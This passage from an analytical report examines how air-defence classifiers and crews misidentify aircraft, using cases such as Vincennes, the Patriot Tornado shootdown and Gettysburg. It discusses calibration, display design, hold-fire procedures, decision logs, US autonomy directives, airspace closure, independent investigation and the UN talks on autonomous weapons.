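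The software also needs a base rate that suits the place. In the test flights that Chen and colleagues used for their drone classifier, a fifth were strikes. Suppose that software built on such a mix gives a drone a 90 per cent probability of attacking, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one drone in 1,000 attacks at the base where the software is running, it has to replace the odds in its training data, 1 to 4, with the local odds of 1 to 999:

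corrected odds = 9 × (1/999) ÷ (1/4) = 0.036

That is a probability of about 3.5 per cent. If one drone in 100 attacks, the probability is 27 per cent. Soldiers can count the local traffic, but the share of attackers is an estimate from intelligence, so the display should show the probability for both a low and a high estimate. The correction also assumes that harmless drones near the base behave like the harmless ones in the training data.

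Even with the right base rate, the software's probabilities may be wrong. Software is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the tracks it scores at 90 per cent are attackers, and likewise for other scores. Suppose testers try a classifier on a realistic mix of traffic and it scores 200 tracks at 90 per cent, but only 120 of them are attackers. The display should show 60 per cent for such tracks. A crew with a firing threshold of 80 per cent would then hold fire on all 200, which spares 80 harmless aircraft but lets 120 attackers through.

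Abstention, which means letting the software decline to answer, can recover most of those attackers. The software measures how far each track lies from the nearest examples in its training data and answers "unknown" beyond a set distance. Suppose that 70 of the 200 tracks are unfamiliar in this sense:

| Tracks scored at 90 per cent | Attackers | Harmless | Share that are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
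| All | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Unfamiliar, now "unknown" | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Familiar | 110 | 20 | 85% |

The familiar tracks are now above the threshold, so the crew can fire on 110 attackers, though it will also hit 20 harmless aircraft. It will miss the other 10 attackers unless it recognises them by some other means.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Patriot had nine missile engagements in 2003, too few to check whether classifications scored at 90 per cent were correct 90 or 70 per cent of the time. Testers therefore depend on staged and simulated attacks, and the calibration holds only for the kinds of traffic they included. An opponent who knew that crews hold fire on "unknown" tracks would try to fly in unfamiliar ways. The "unknown" label should therefore trigger an action, such as another query, a camera turned towards the object or an order to take cover.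 At Tower 22, an unknown object was on the radar for about four minutes and nobody assessed it.

### A display that shows the climb

After the loss of flight 655, the Navy's TADMUS programme tried to design a display around how officers think. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that in earlier simulator tests experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later. All three errors may have occurred on Vincennes.

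The new display was for the captain and the tactical action officer. An arrow beside each track's data shows whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending, so they don't have to remember its previous altitude. A larger panel plots the selected aircraft's altitude against its distance, along with its past path and the range of each side's weapons. Another panel lists the planned responses and when to carry them out. The arrow has few drawbacks, but the software has to average several altitude readings because they contain errors, which delays the display of a real dive by a few seconds.

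Another panel, the "basis for assessment", lists the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, what the crew doesn't know, and what it must assume to accept the assessment. To call an aircraft a threat, for instance, the crew may have to assume that it carries a weapon. Seeing this assumption listed could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look.

Eight expert teams tried an earlier version in 32 simulator runs. Each team ran four scenarios with many ambiguous contacts near a coast, two with its usual displays alone and two with the new display added. The researchers varied the order. Five other experts decided which contacts were important.

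| Measure | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Important contacts named early and midway | Significantly more |
| Important contacts named late | About the same |
| Timely defence against imminent threats | Significantly more often |
| Warning threatening tracks or pointing radar at them | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Significantly fewer |

The officers were looking at the new display in 66 per cent of checks made once a minute. They rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 and its ease of use at 4.16 out of 5. They used the evidence panel less than the quick summaries but thought the panel would help them avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft.

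The trial is encouraging, mainly because experienced officers improved with a display they had barely used before. But the reported measures do not include how often teams fired on harmless aircraft, which is the outcome that matters most after Vincennes. The trial also did not test the panels separately, so it is unclear how much the altitude arrow contributed. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test on sensor messages (t = 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom) only just passes the usual standard of significance and appears to treat 16 pairs of observations from eight teams as independent.

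The result on timely defence is also weakened by the fact that Morrison and colleagues scored it with a modified version of an index on which experts had trouble agreeing. Johnston, Paris and Smith acknowledge this trouble in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. They revised the index and retrained the raters for the programme's last experiment. It compared eight six-person teams using the ordinary simulator with eight that had the new display and about five and a half hours of extra training. Decision-making improved, but this design cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the training.

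### Evidence on both sides

Liebhaber and Feher later proposed a new evidence panel, partly because officers had found the software behind the first one too simple. Each cue has a bar whose length shows how much the cue affects the threat rating. Bars for cues that raise the rating are on one side and bars for cues that lower it are on the other, with the raw readings between them. The panel also shows how the aircraft's threat rating has changed and lists its earlier track numbers, which would have helped the Vincennes crew. Liebhaber and Feher had not yet tested the panel on crews.

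Two columns of bars still show only how threatening the track is. In the first designers' interviews, officers had also asked to compare alternative explanations, which requires a column for each. For flight 655, an "airliner" column would have listed the climb, the civil code and the airway, and an "attacking F-14" column would have listed the single military reply. The unanswered calls on the military frequency would have appeared in both, so an officer could see that they did not help to decide between the two explanations. These lists take longer to read, however, and an officer with ten seconds left can take in an arrow but probably not two lists.

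The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted preferred rating threats as "high", "medium" or "low" because numbers suggest a precision that the ratings lack. Using words is sensible when a score is untested. A calibrated probability deserves more trust, and a captain who may be looking at an airliner needs to know whether "high" means 30 per cent or 90. The display could show the word with its tested probability range beside it.

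### Before the shot

With a hold-fire default, the system cannot launch until a person acts, and it returns to that state whenever IFF or a data link fails. This protects friendly jets when the crew is least able to recognise them. A captain who has 35 seconds to decide has time for an extra five-second confirmation, which would use up all the time of a captain who has only five. The default therefore suits aircraft and slow drones, but a ship needs another setting for fast missiles flying just above the sea.

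The control must also do what its name suggests. According to Hawley's later account, an order to make Patriot launchers ready led to Nathan White's death because carrying out the order was also the last step before firing. A console could display a warning beside the control that the next action will launch a missile.

A rule requiring a second source protects against a single bad reading only if the second source can't fail for the same reason. Suppose IFF wrongly makes 410 of 41,000 friendly flights (1 per cent) look hostile. A second source with the same error rate and no shared faults would leave about four flights misidentified. If half of the IFF errors come from a fault that also causes errors in the second source, about 200 remain. For Gettysburg, the carrier's approach controllers would have been a good second source, because the first jet had already checked in with them.

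The rule prevents a crew from firing at a real threat when no second source is available in time. A commander could be allowed to fire based on one source in the last seconds before the deadline, but a crew that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile usually believes it has reached those seconds.

The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which provide another kind of independent evidence. Friendly jets fly home along an agreed path, so a battery crew that knows the path has a reason to doubt a hostile label on a jet following it. The Tornado was already following published speeds and heights, so a corridor helps only if planners check it against the positions of the batteries and the flight profiles their software classifies as missiles. Planners also have to change the corridor, because an enemy who discovers it can use it too. A damaged jet may be unable to follow it.

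### Someone to object, and a way to stop

U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes of the Gettysburg shootdown. One officer, the designated challenger, would be responsible for providing that backup. The challenger would have a separate console and take no part in the engagement. They would state the most likely harmless explanation and name a reading that could confirm it.

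An objection alone may not be enough. An officer on Vincennes said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand and carried on. The procedure should require a response to the objection, such as having someone read aloud from a console the aircraft's altitude and whether it is climbing or descending before the captain can fire. That would take perhaps five seconds. The Air Force's inspector general recommended a similar challenger role after the Kabul strike, but he and the Navy were making judgements after accidents, and neither tested whether a challenger works. A challenger who objects to every track would soon have little influence, so the role should begin when a shot becomes likely.

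Senior commanders can also raise doubts. According to Marine Corps Times, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's accumulated risk and that a correct assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

A cease-fire call is the last safeguard. The Navy already has a code word for possible friendly fire, "Bittersweet", but Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop, The War Zone reports. A dependable call needs one word that anyone may use, a circuit that reaches every firing console, and an acknowledgement from each operator. Crews can test it by measuring the time from the start of the call until no launcher can fire. Gettysburg's second launch came about 40 seconds after the first, so a crew that needed 20 seconds to stop would have had about 20 seconds to notice the mistake.

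Such drills require ships to train together and redo the parts that go wrong. One strike group official told investigators that they "never really got a chance to learn from the integration" because a two-day exercise left no time to try anything again.

A false cease-fire call could also be deadly, because a missile flying at 600 knots covers five nautical miles during a 30-second halt. An enemy might imitate the call on an open radio channel. Stopping only the shot at the named track would reduce both dangers, but the caller would need to know the track number, which the airman under fire near Gettysburg did not have.

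### Where and when automatic mode may run

A commander can limit automatic mode to a sector, a band of altitudes and a set period, after which it switches off unless someone renews it. A Patriot battery near a Kuwaiti air base might use automatic mode against objects falling from very high altitude but not against anything on the route jets take back to the base. When a raid is likely, a ship might switch it on towards open sea for 20 minutes but keep it off towards the carrier.

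Limits on automatic mode fail if the enemy fires many missiles at once from a direction where it is off. A pre-planned raid setting that one officer can switch on would shorten the delay, but it would remove the protection from any friendly jet in the sector. The limits would not have changed the outcome for Gettysburg, Vincennes or flight 752, because people decided to fire in all three cases.

### Patriot after 2003

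After Patriot's mistakes in Iraq, the Defense Science Board proposed fixing Mode 4 IFF, improving the exchange of tracks between air defence systems, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder, with aircraft and missiles attacking at the same time. In an unclassified extract from its full report, which Hawley quotes, the board called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

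The Army then wrote new software and added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post. The new centre was meant to give more people a wider picture, like the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, and perhaps to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van. Its staff had to work quickly, since Hawley says the crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, although other accounts say about a minute. The wider picture helps a battery with poor communications, but Vincennes and Gettysburg both had combat information centres and still misidentified the aircraft they shot down.

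The test of the new software and centre, held after training that ran into the summer of 2006, had disappointing results. Hawley reports, without giving figures, that simulated friendly fire was still far too frequent, as were the dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost connections that can lead to it. He also warns that the test crews were poorly trained, so it is hard to tell whether the changes failed or the crews could not use them. Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

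Giving operators more control seems to have an easily overlooked drawback, which is that they must learn to make each decision handed back to them well. Hawley's team therefore proposed training based on active thinking and repeated practice with feedback, and the Army began to adopt this approach.

### Recording what the crew saw

After a shot, investigators need to know what each screen showed, what people said and in what order. Nobody recorded the internal voice circuit on Vincennes, and for almost a year the Danish army gave the wrong time for the shots at Borris. A decision log could save the sensor data, the labels and scores, the contents of each console's screen, every button press, the audio from all voice circuits, and the software version and mode. The screen contents matter because a system can hold correct data that no one has called up on a screen.

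All of these recordings, including voice and combat system data, have to share one clock. On Vincennes, the altitude reports became wrong about 20 seconds before Rogers turned the key. If the voice recorder's clock had been 25 seconds ahead of the combat system's, the false reports would have appeared to start after his decision, too late to have influenced it.

Someone outside the crew should copy the log before interviews begin. Software calculates a short digital fingerprint from the copy, and another organisation keeps the fingerprint. If anybody alters the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the one kept. Witnesses then describe what they remember before they watch the replay, because a replay can create memories they did not have. Investigators can compare these accounts with the replay to see where the crew's understanding differed from what the screens showed.

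Logging takes no time away from the decision and causes no misses. Recording ten voice circuits at telephone quality takes only about seven gigabytes a day, although screen recordings take much more. Secrecy is a greater problem, since a captured log would show an enemy how the system and its crew react. People may also speak less freely if they expect lawyers to listen, which could discourage the challenger. Using the logs for routine training would make them seem less like a trap. Johnston and colleagues had teams replay and pause their own simulated engagements to discuss the decisions they found difficult.

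Johnston and colleagues also recorded which screens the tactical action officer looked at, which a log of the screens does not show. They used a device that measured the officer's eye movements 250 times a second. On a warship, such a device could have shown whether the air defence adviser ever looked at the altitude on his console, though not whether he understood it.

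## Rules, testing and outside investigation

Armed forces can mostly choose whether to adopt better displays and decision logs. The main American rule on automated weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires testing but exempts most air defence systems from its highest level of review. International law requires precautions before an attack but sets no acceptable rate of false alarms. No armed force appears to publish its own software's rate. After a mistaken shot, the force that fired usually conducts the investigation.

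### Directive 3000.09 in December 2026

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026). The memorandum gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

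The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

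The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. The legal affairs site Lawfare explains that the directive does not ban any type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon think it does. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even when an operator supervises it and can override it.

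A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode, unless the official meant the decision to switch that mode on.

Both kinds of weapon must pass realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and must be tested again after later software changes. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Both requirements address faults in earlier accidents, such as the order to ready Patriot launchers in 2003 and the unreliable IFF on Gettysburg. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it gives no figure for acceptable performance.

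### The exemption for urgent defence

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select only equipment, not people, as targets.

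Together these exemptions cover nearly all air defence. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles fits the first, and weapons whose crews select the target, as on Vincennes and Gettysburg, fit the second. Exempt systems still need testing, training and a legal review, but the three officials do not have to verify that the design and the plan for using it account for "risks to non-targets".

The exemption makes some sense, because ships have used such defences for decades and a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. But years of use do not guarantee that a system distinguishes friends from enemies well. Patriot had been in service for 19 years when its software misclassified a British Tornado as a missile.

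The exemption also depends on what a system is intended to do. A system meant to intercept missiles remains exempt even if its software sometimes selects a friendly jet, which would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive. The directive does not explain whether an aircraft with people aboard is a materiel target.

It is harder to tell whether the directive covers decision aids. It treats a weapon that finds and ranks targets for an operator as semi-autonomous, but it covers only weapon systems, so a separate program that merges intelligence and recommends targets could fall outside it. CSIS proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to shot as a weapon system. This would bring threat scoring under the directive wherever it runs, but would also require reviewing far more software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*,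 favours updating the existing definitions instead.

A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that start with a recommendation from decision-support software. Gallego worried about the 90-day deadline and shorter testing. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded system into killing allied civilians or troops so that the host country would withdraw American basing or overflight rights.

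Congress may impose its own rules. A Senate committee approved provisions on autonomous weapons in its 2026 defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would make the Pentagon report autonomous weapon incidents and testing details to Congress. In mid-November, both chambers still had to agree on and pass the annual defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

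### Faster approval, uncertain monitoring

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its main terms. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Sensors that only listen or watch will not undergo extensive review. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

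Delays in delivering equipment can lead to deaths, since a base like Tower 22 is defenceless against drones until the right equipment arrives. But a gun crew may still fire on the basis of a label from a sensor used only for surveillance, and software tested at a desert base will have to handle very different air traffic beside an airport. It therefore matters a great deal whether reviewers treat moving the software to a new site as a material change.

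The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring matters because a classifier's false alarm rate changes with the traffic around it, so a good test result can go out of date.

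### Legal reviews and precautions

A legal weapons review examines whether a new weapon would break international law when used as intended. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a member, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The treaty does not require states to publish the results, and few do.

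Such reviews suit a new bullet better than a classifier, because the harm a classifier does depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose software wrongly labels one harmless flight in 1,000 hostile. It would raise a false alarm every 200 days on average over a stretch of sea with five flights a day, but every two days beside an airport with 500. A lawyer who approves the software at purchase cannot know where it will be used, so someone needs to review it again for each kind of site.

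Article 57 of the same treaty imposes a separate duty to take precautions in each attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The treaty defines "attacks" to include violence in defence, so firing at an approaching aircraft counts as an attack.

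Lawyers generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, and a captain with 35 seconds can do very little. The planners who chose the automatic mode, positioned the battery and decided whether to give it a list of airline departures had much more time.

### How many test flights are enough

Someone reviewing a classifier would need its false alarm rate in realistic traffic, and enough test data to trust the figure. Suppose the true rate is r. If flights are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n flights is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when:

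n ≈ 3 ÷ r

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, about 71 per cent of "hostile" labels would be correct in the traffic of the 2003 Iraq campaign. Testers would need about 30,000 flights without a false alarm to show with 95 per cent confidence that software is at least that good. If one false alarm occurred, they would need about 47,000 flights in total. At 50 sorties a day, a test range would take 600 days to fly 30,000, while Lockheed Martin plans a new Aegis version every six months.

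Testers can save time by running each new version on recorded traffic. A radar that sees 1,500 flights a day collects 30,000 in 20 days. Most will be easily classified airliners cruising along published routes. If only 30 of the flights are military jets descending with broken IFF, the system could classify all 30 correctly and its true false alarm rate for such flights could still be about 10 per cent. A reviewer therefore needs separate results for the difficult cases, many of which testers will have to stage.

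The reviewer also needs to know the software version and settings, how often IFF and the data links were working, how the testers established what each aircraft really was, and whether they counted false alarms per flight or per radar update. If the software wrongly labels a jet for two seconds of an hour-long flight, the error affects a tiny share of radar updates but still counts as a false alarm for that flight.

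Researchers publish error rates for experimental classifiers, usually measured on simulated flights, but no armed force appears to publish them for a system in service. The Pentagon would not reveal which weapons had been through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Trump's memorandum ordered standard testing methods within 120 days "at appropriate classification levels", so parts of the methods may also be kept secret.

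There is good reason to withhold some of this information, because an enemy who knew which speeds and altitudes the software classifies as harmless would fly at them. An overall false alarm rate for each broad type of traffic would reveal much less, and allied pilots who fly near the batteries have a strong claim to know it.

### Keeping airliners away from missiles

Closing the airspace protects airliners better than any classifier, because it leaves no airliners there for a launcher's crew to misidentify. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, lets each state close its airspace for military or safety reasons. An amendment agreed in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Under the treaty's rules, states must also coordinate dangerous military activity with air traffic control.

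Other governments can only warn airlines or ban their own airlines from the airspace. American regulators barred US airlines from Iranian airspace shortly before flight 752 took off from Tehran, but the order did not apply to the flight's Ukrainian operator.

After that shootdown, Canada started the Safer Skies Initiative, which encourages states and airlines to share information about conflict zones. In 2023, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, revised its manual on assessing the risks of flying near these zones. These steps improved the advice available to airlines, but the state that controls the airspace still decides whether to close it.

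A state may misjudge the danger to airliners in its own airspace. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over the fighting in its east only below 32,000 feet when a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 at 33,000 feet, killing 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, and that 160 flights had crossed the area that day. In December 2024, almost five years after Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people.

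States keep airspace open partly because closing it is certain to cause disruption, while an accident is unlikely. Suppose an eight-hour closure would delay 30 departures with 150 people each, for a total of 36,000 passenger-hours. If the closure removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing one flight, it saves 0.15 lives on average. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, that is about 53,000 hours of life. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, it is about 5,300 hours. Losing an hour of life is far worse than spending an hour in a departure lounge, so a closure can be worthwhile even at the lower risk. But officials will not order a closure if they expect no shooting.

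Closing airspace before a missile launch may warn the enemy, and closing it afterwards may suggest that the government expects to be hit. States that collect fees from foreign airlines also lose money when they close their airspace. The military knows which batteries are on alert, but civil traffic is often directed by a separate civil authority, which must deal with thousands of stranded passengers. A standing agreement could close the airspace automatically for a few hours whenever air defences go to their highest alert, so that officials would not have to debate the closure during the alert.

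Poor coordination can also cause needless closures, as the dispute over the military's laser at El Paso probably did.

### Who investigates

Under the Chicago Convention's rules, the state where a civil aircraft crashes leads the investigation, though it may hand the work to another state. Iran therefore led the investigation of flight 752, which its own missiles had shot down. Ukraine handed the MH17 investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost 196 citizens. The rules do not cover military aircraft or strikes on the ground, so armed forces generally investigate those themselves.

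| Incident | Lead investigator | Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | A US Navy admiral | A censored report with recorded altitudes | Parts of the report |
| MH17, 2014 | Dutch Safety Board | A full technical report | American satellite images |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Iran's civil accident investigators | A final report | The launcher's recordings |
| Kabul strike, 2021 | The US Air Force's inspector general | A briefing on the findings | The full report |
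| Tower 22, 2024 | US Army | Part of a file of more than 4,500 pages | Over half of the pages |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | US Navy | A redacted investigation | Many of its conclusions |

ICAO also sent its own fact-finding team after the loss of flight 655, but it depended on the United States for the ship's data.

A force that investigates itself decides who was at fault and what the public may read. The Navy's summary of the Gettysburg shootdown left out the IFF fault, and the Danish army corrected the time it had given for the Borris shots only after journalists found a resident's message. An outside investigator would have been more likely to question the omission and the wrong time, though neither proves bad faith.

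Even an independent inquiry into a classification error needs data from the side that fired. Canada's team could not establish how the launcher that fired on flight 752 had become misaligned, because it never examined the launcher's recordings. Dutch investigators could identify the type of weapon that hit MH17 without help from whoever fired it, because they had the wreckage with missile fragments in it, but a misread display leaves no such physical evidence.

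Outside inquiries, like decision logs, could help an enemy and make crews less candid. Those risks justify withholding details of radar performance and perhaps some testimony, but not a timeline of who knew what. In 1988, when Aegis was its most modern naval defence system, the Pentagon published the airliner's altitude minute by minute, with no obvious damage to security.

A workable compromise is a permanent team with security clearances, a legal right to see the logs, and a place outside the chain of command responsible for the firing. It would publish the sequence of events, any faults the force already knew about, and its recommended changes. It would give the technical details to legislators in secret. The Government Accountability Office already works somewhat like this on weapons programmes. Such a team could better judge whether a mistake was reasonable, because it could examine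 what the organisation knew as well as what the crew believed. This arrangement would not help where a government refuses to let anyone in, as Iran did with its launcher.

### The commission and the UN talks

Diplomats discussing military AI have focused mainly on autonomous weapons. Since 2023 they have also paid growing attention to other military uses, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, partly through summits on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The Dutch government set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body, alongside these summits. Its September 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, recommends that armed forces build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keep checking them throughout its life. It also recommends that people remain responsible for the use of force and keep control of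 any decision to use nuclear weapons.

This approach fits air defence well, because the Patriot crews of 2003 inherited faults from designers and trainers. It also covers decision aids, which talks about autonomous weapons tend to leave out. But the recommendations are not binding, and a principle such as "responsible by design" does not specify how many false alarms a tester should accept.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members normally decide by consensus. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that states still disagreed about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and how to ensure human control. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments did not decide whether it will be legally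 binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

Supporters of binding rules got less than they wanted. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had urged states to approve negotiations on a new protocol to the convention. Supporters argue that a government can drop a voluntary safeguard whenever it becomes inconvenient. For example, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon rejected conditions set by the AI company Anthropic, which did not want its products used in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

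The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Opponents often argue that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons, and that a treaty would restrain only the states that obey it. Trump's memorandum similarly accuses rivals of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. It is reasonable to fear that rivals would ignore a treaty, but that fear applies to every arms treaty, and states have still found some worth having. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes the dispute over a binding treaty as an impasse that has held up the wider effort.

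The rules would probably cover defensive systems if the experts adopt a definition like the Pentagon's, since a Patriot battery in automatic mode selects and engages targets without further human input. States that rely on such defences are unlikely to accept a ban on them. Limits on what the systems may target, where they may operate and for how long are more plausible, and many crews could already apply them.

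A binding treaty would probably still exclude decision aids, because a person selects the target. In that case, it would not cover the shots fired by Vincennes and Gettysburg or at flight 752, where people chose the target using wrong or incomplete information.
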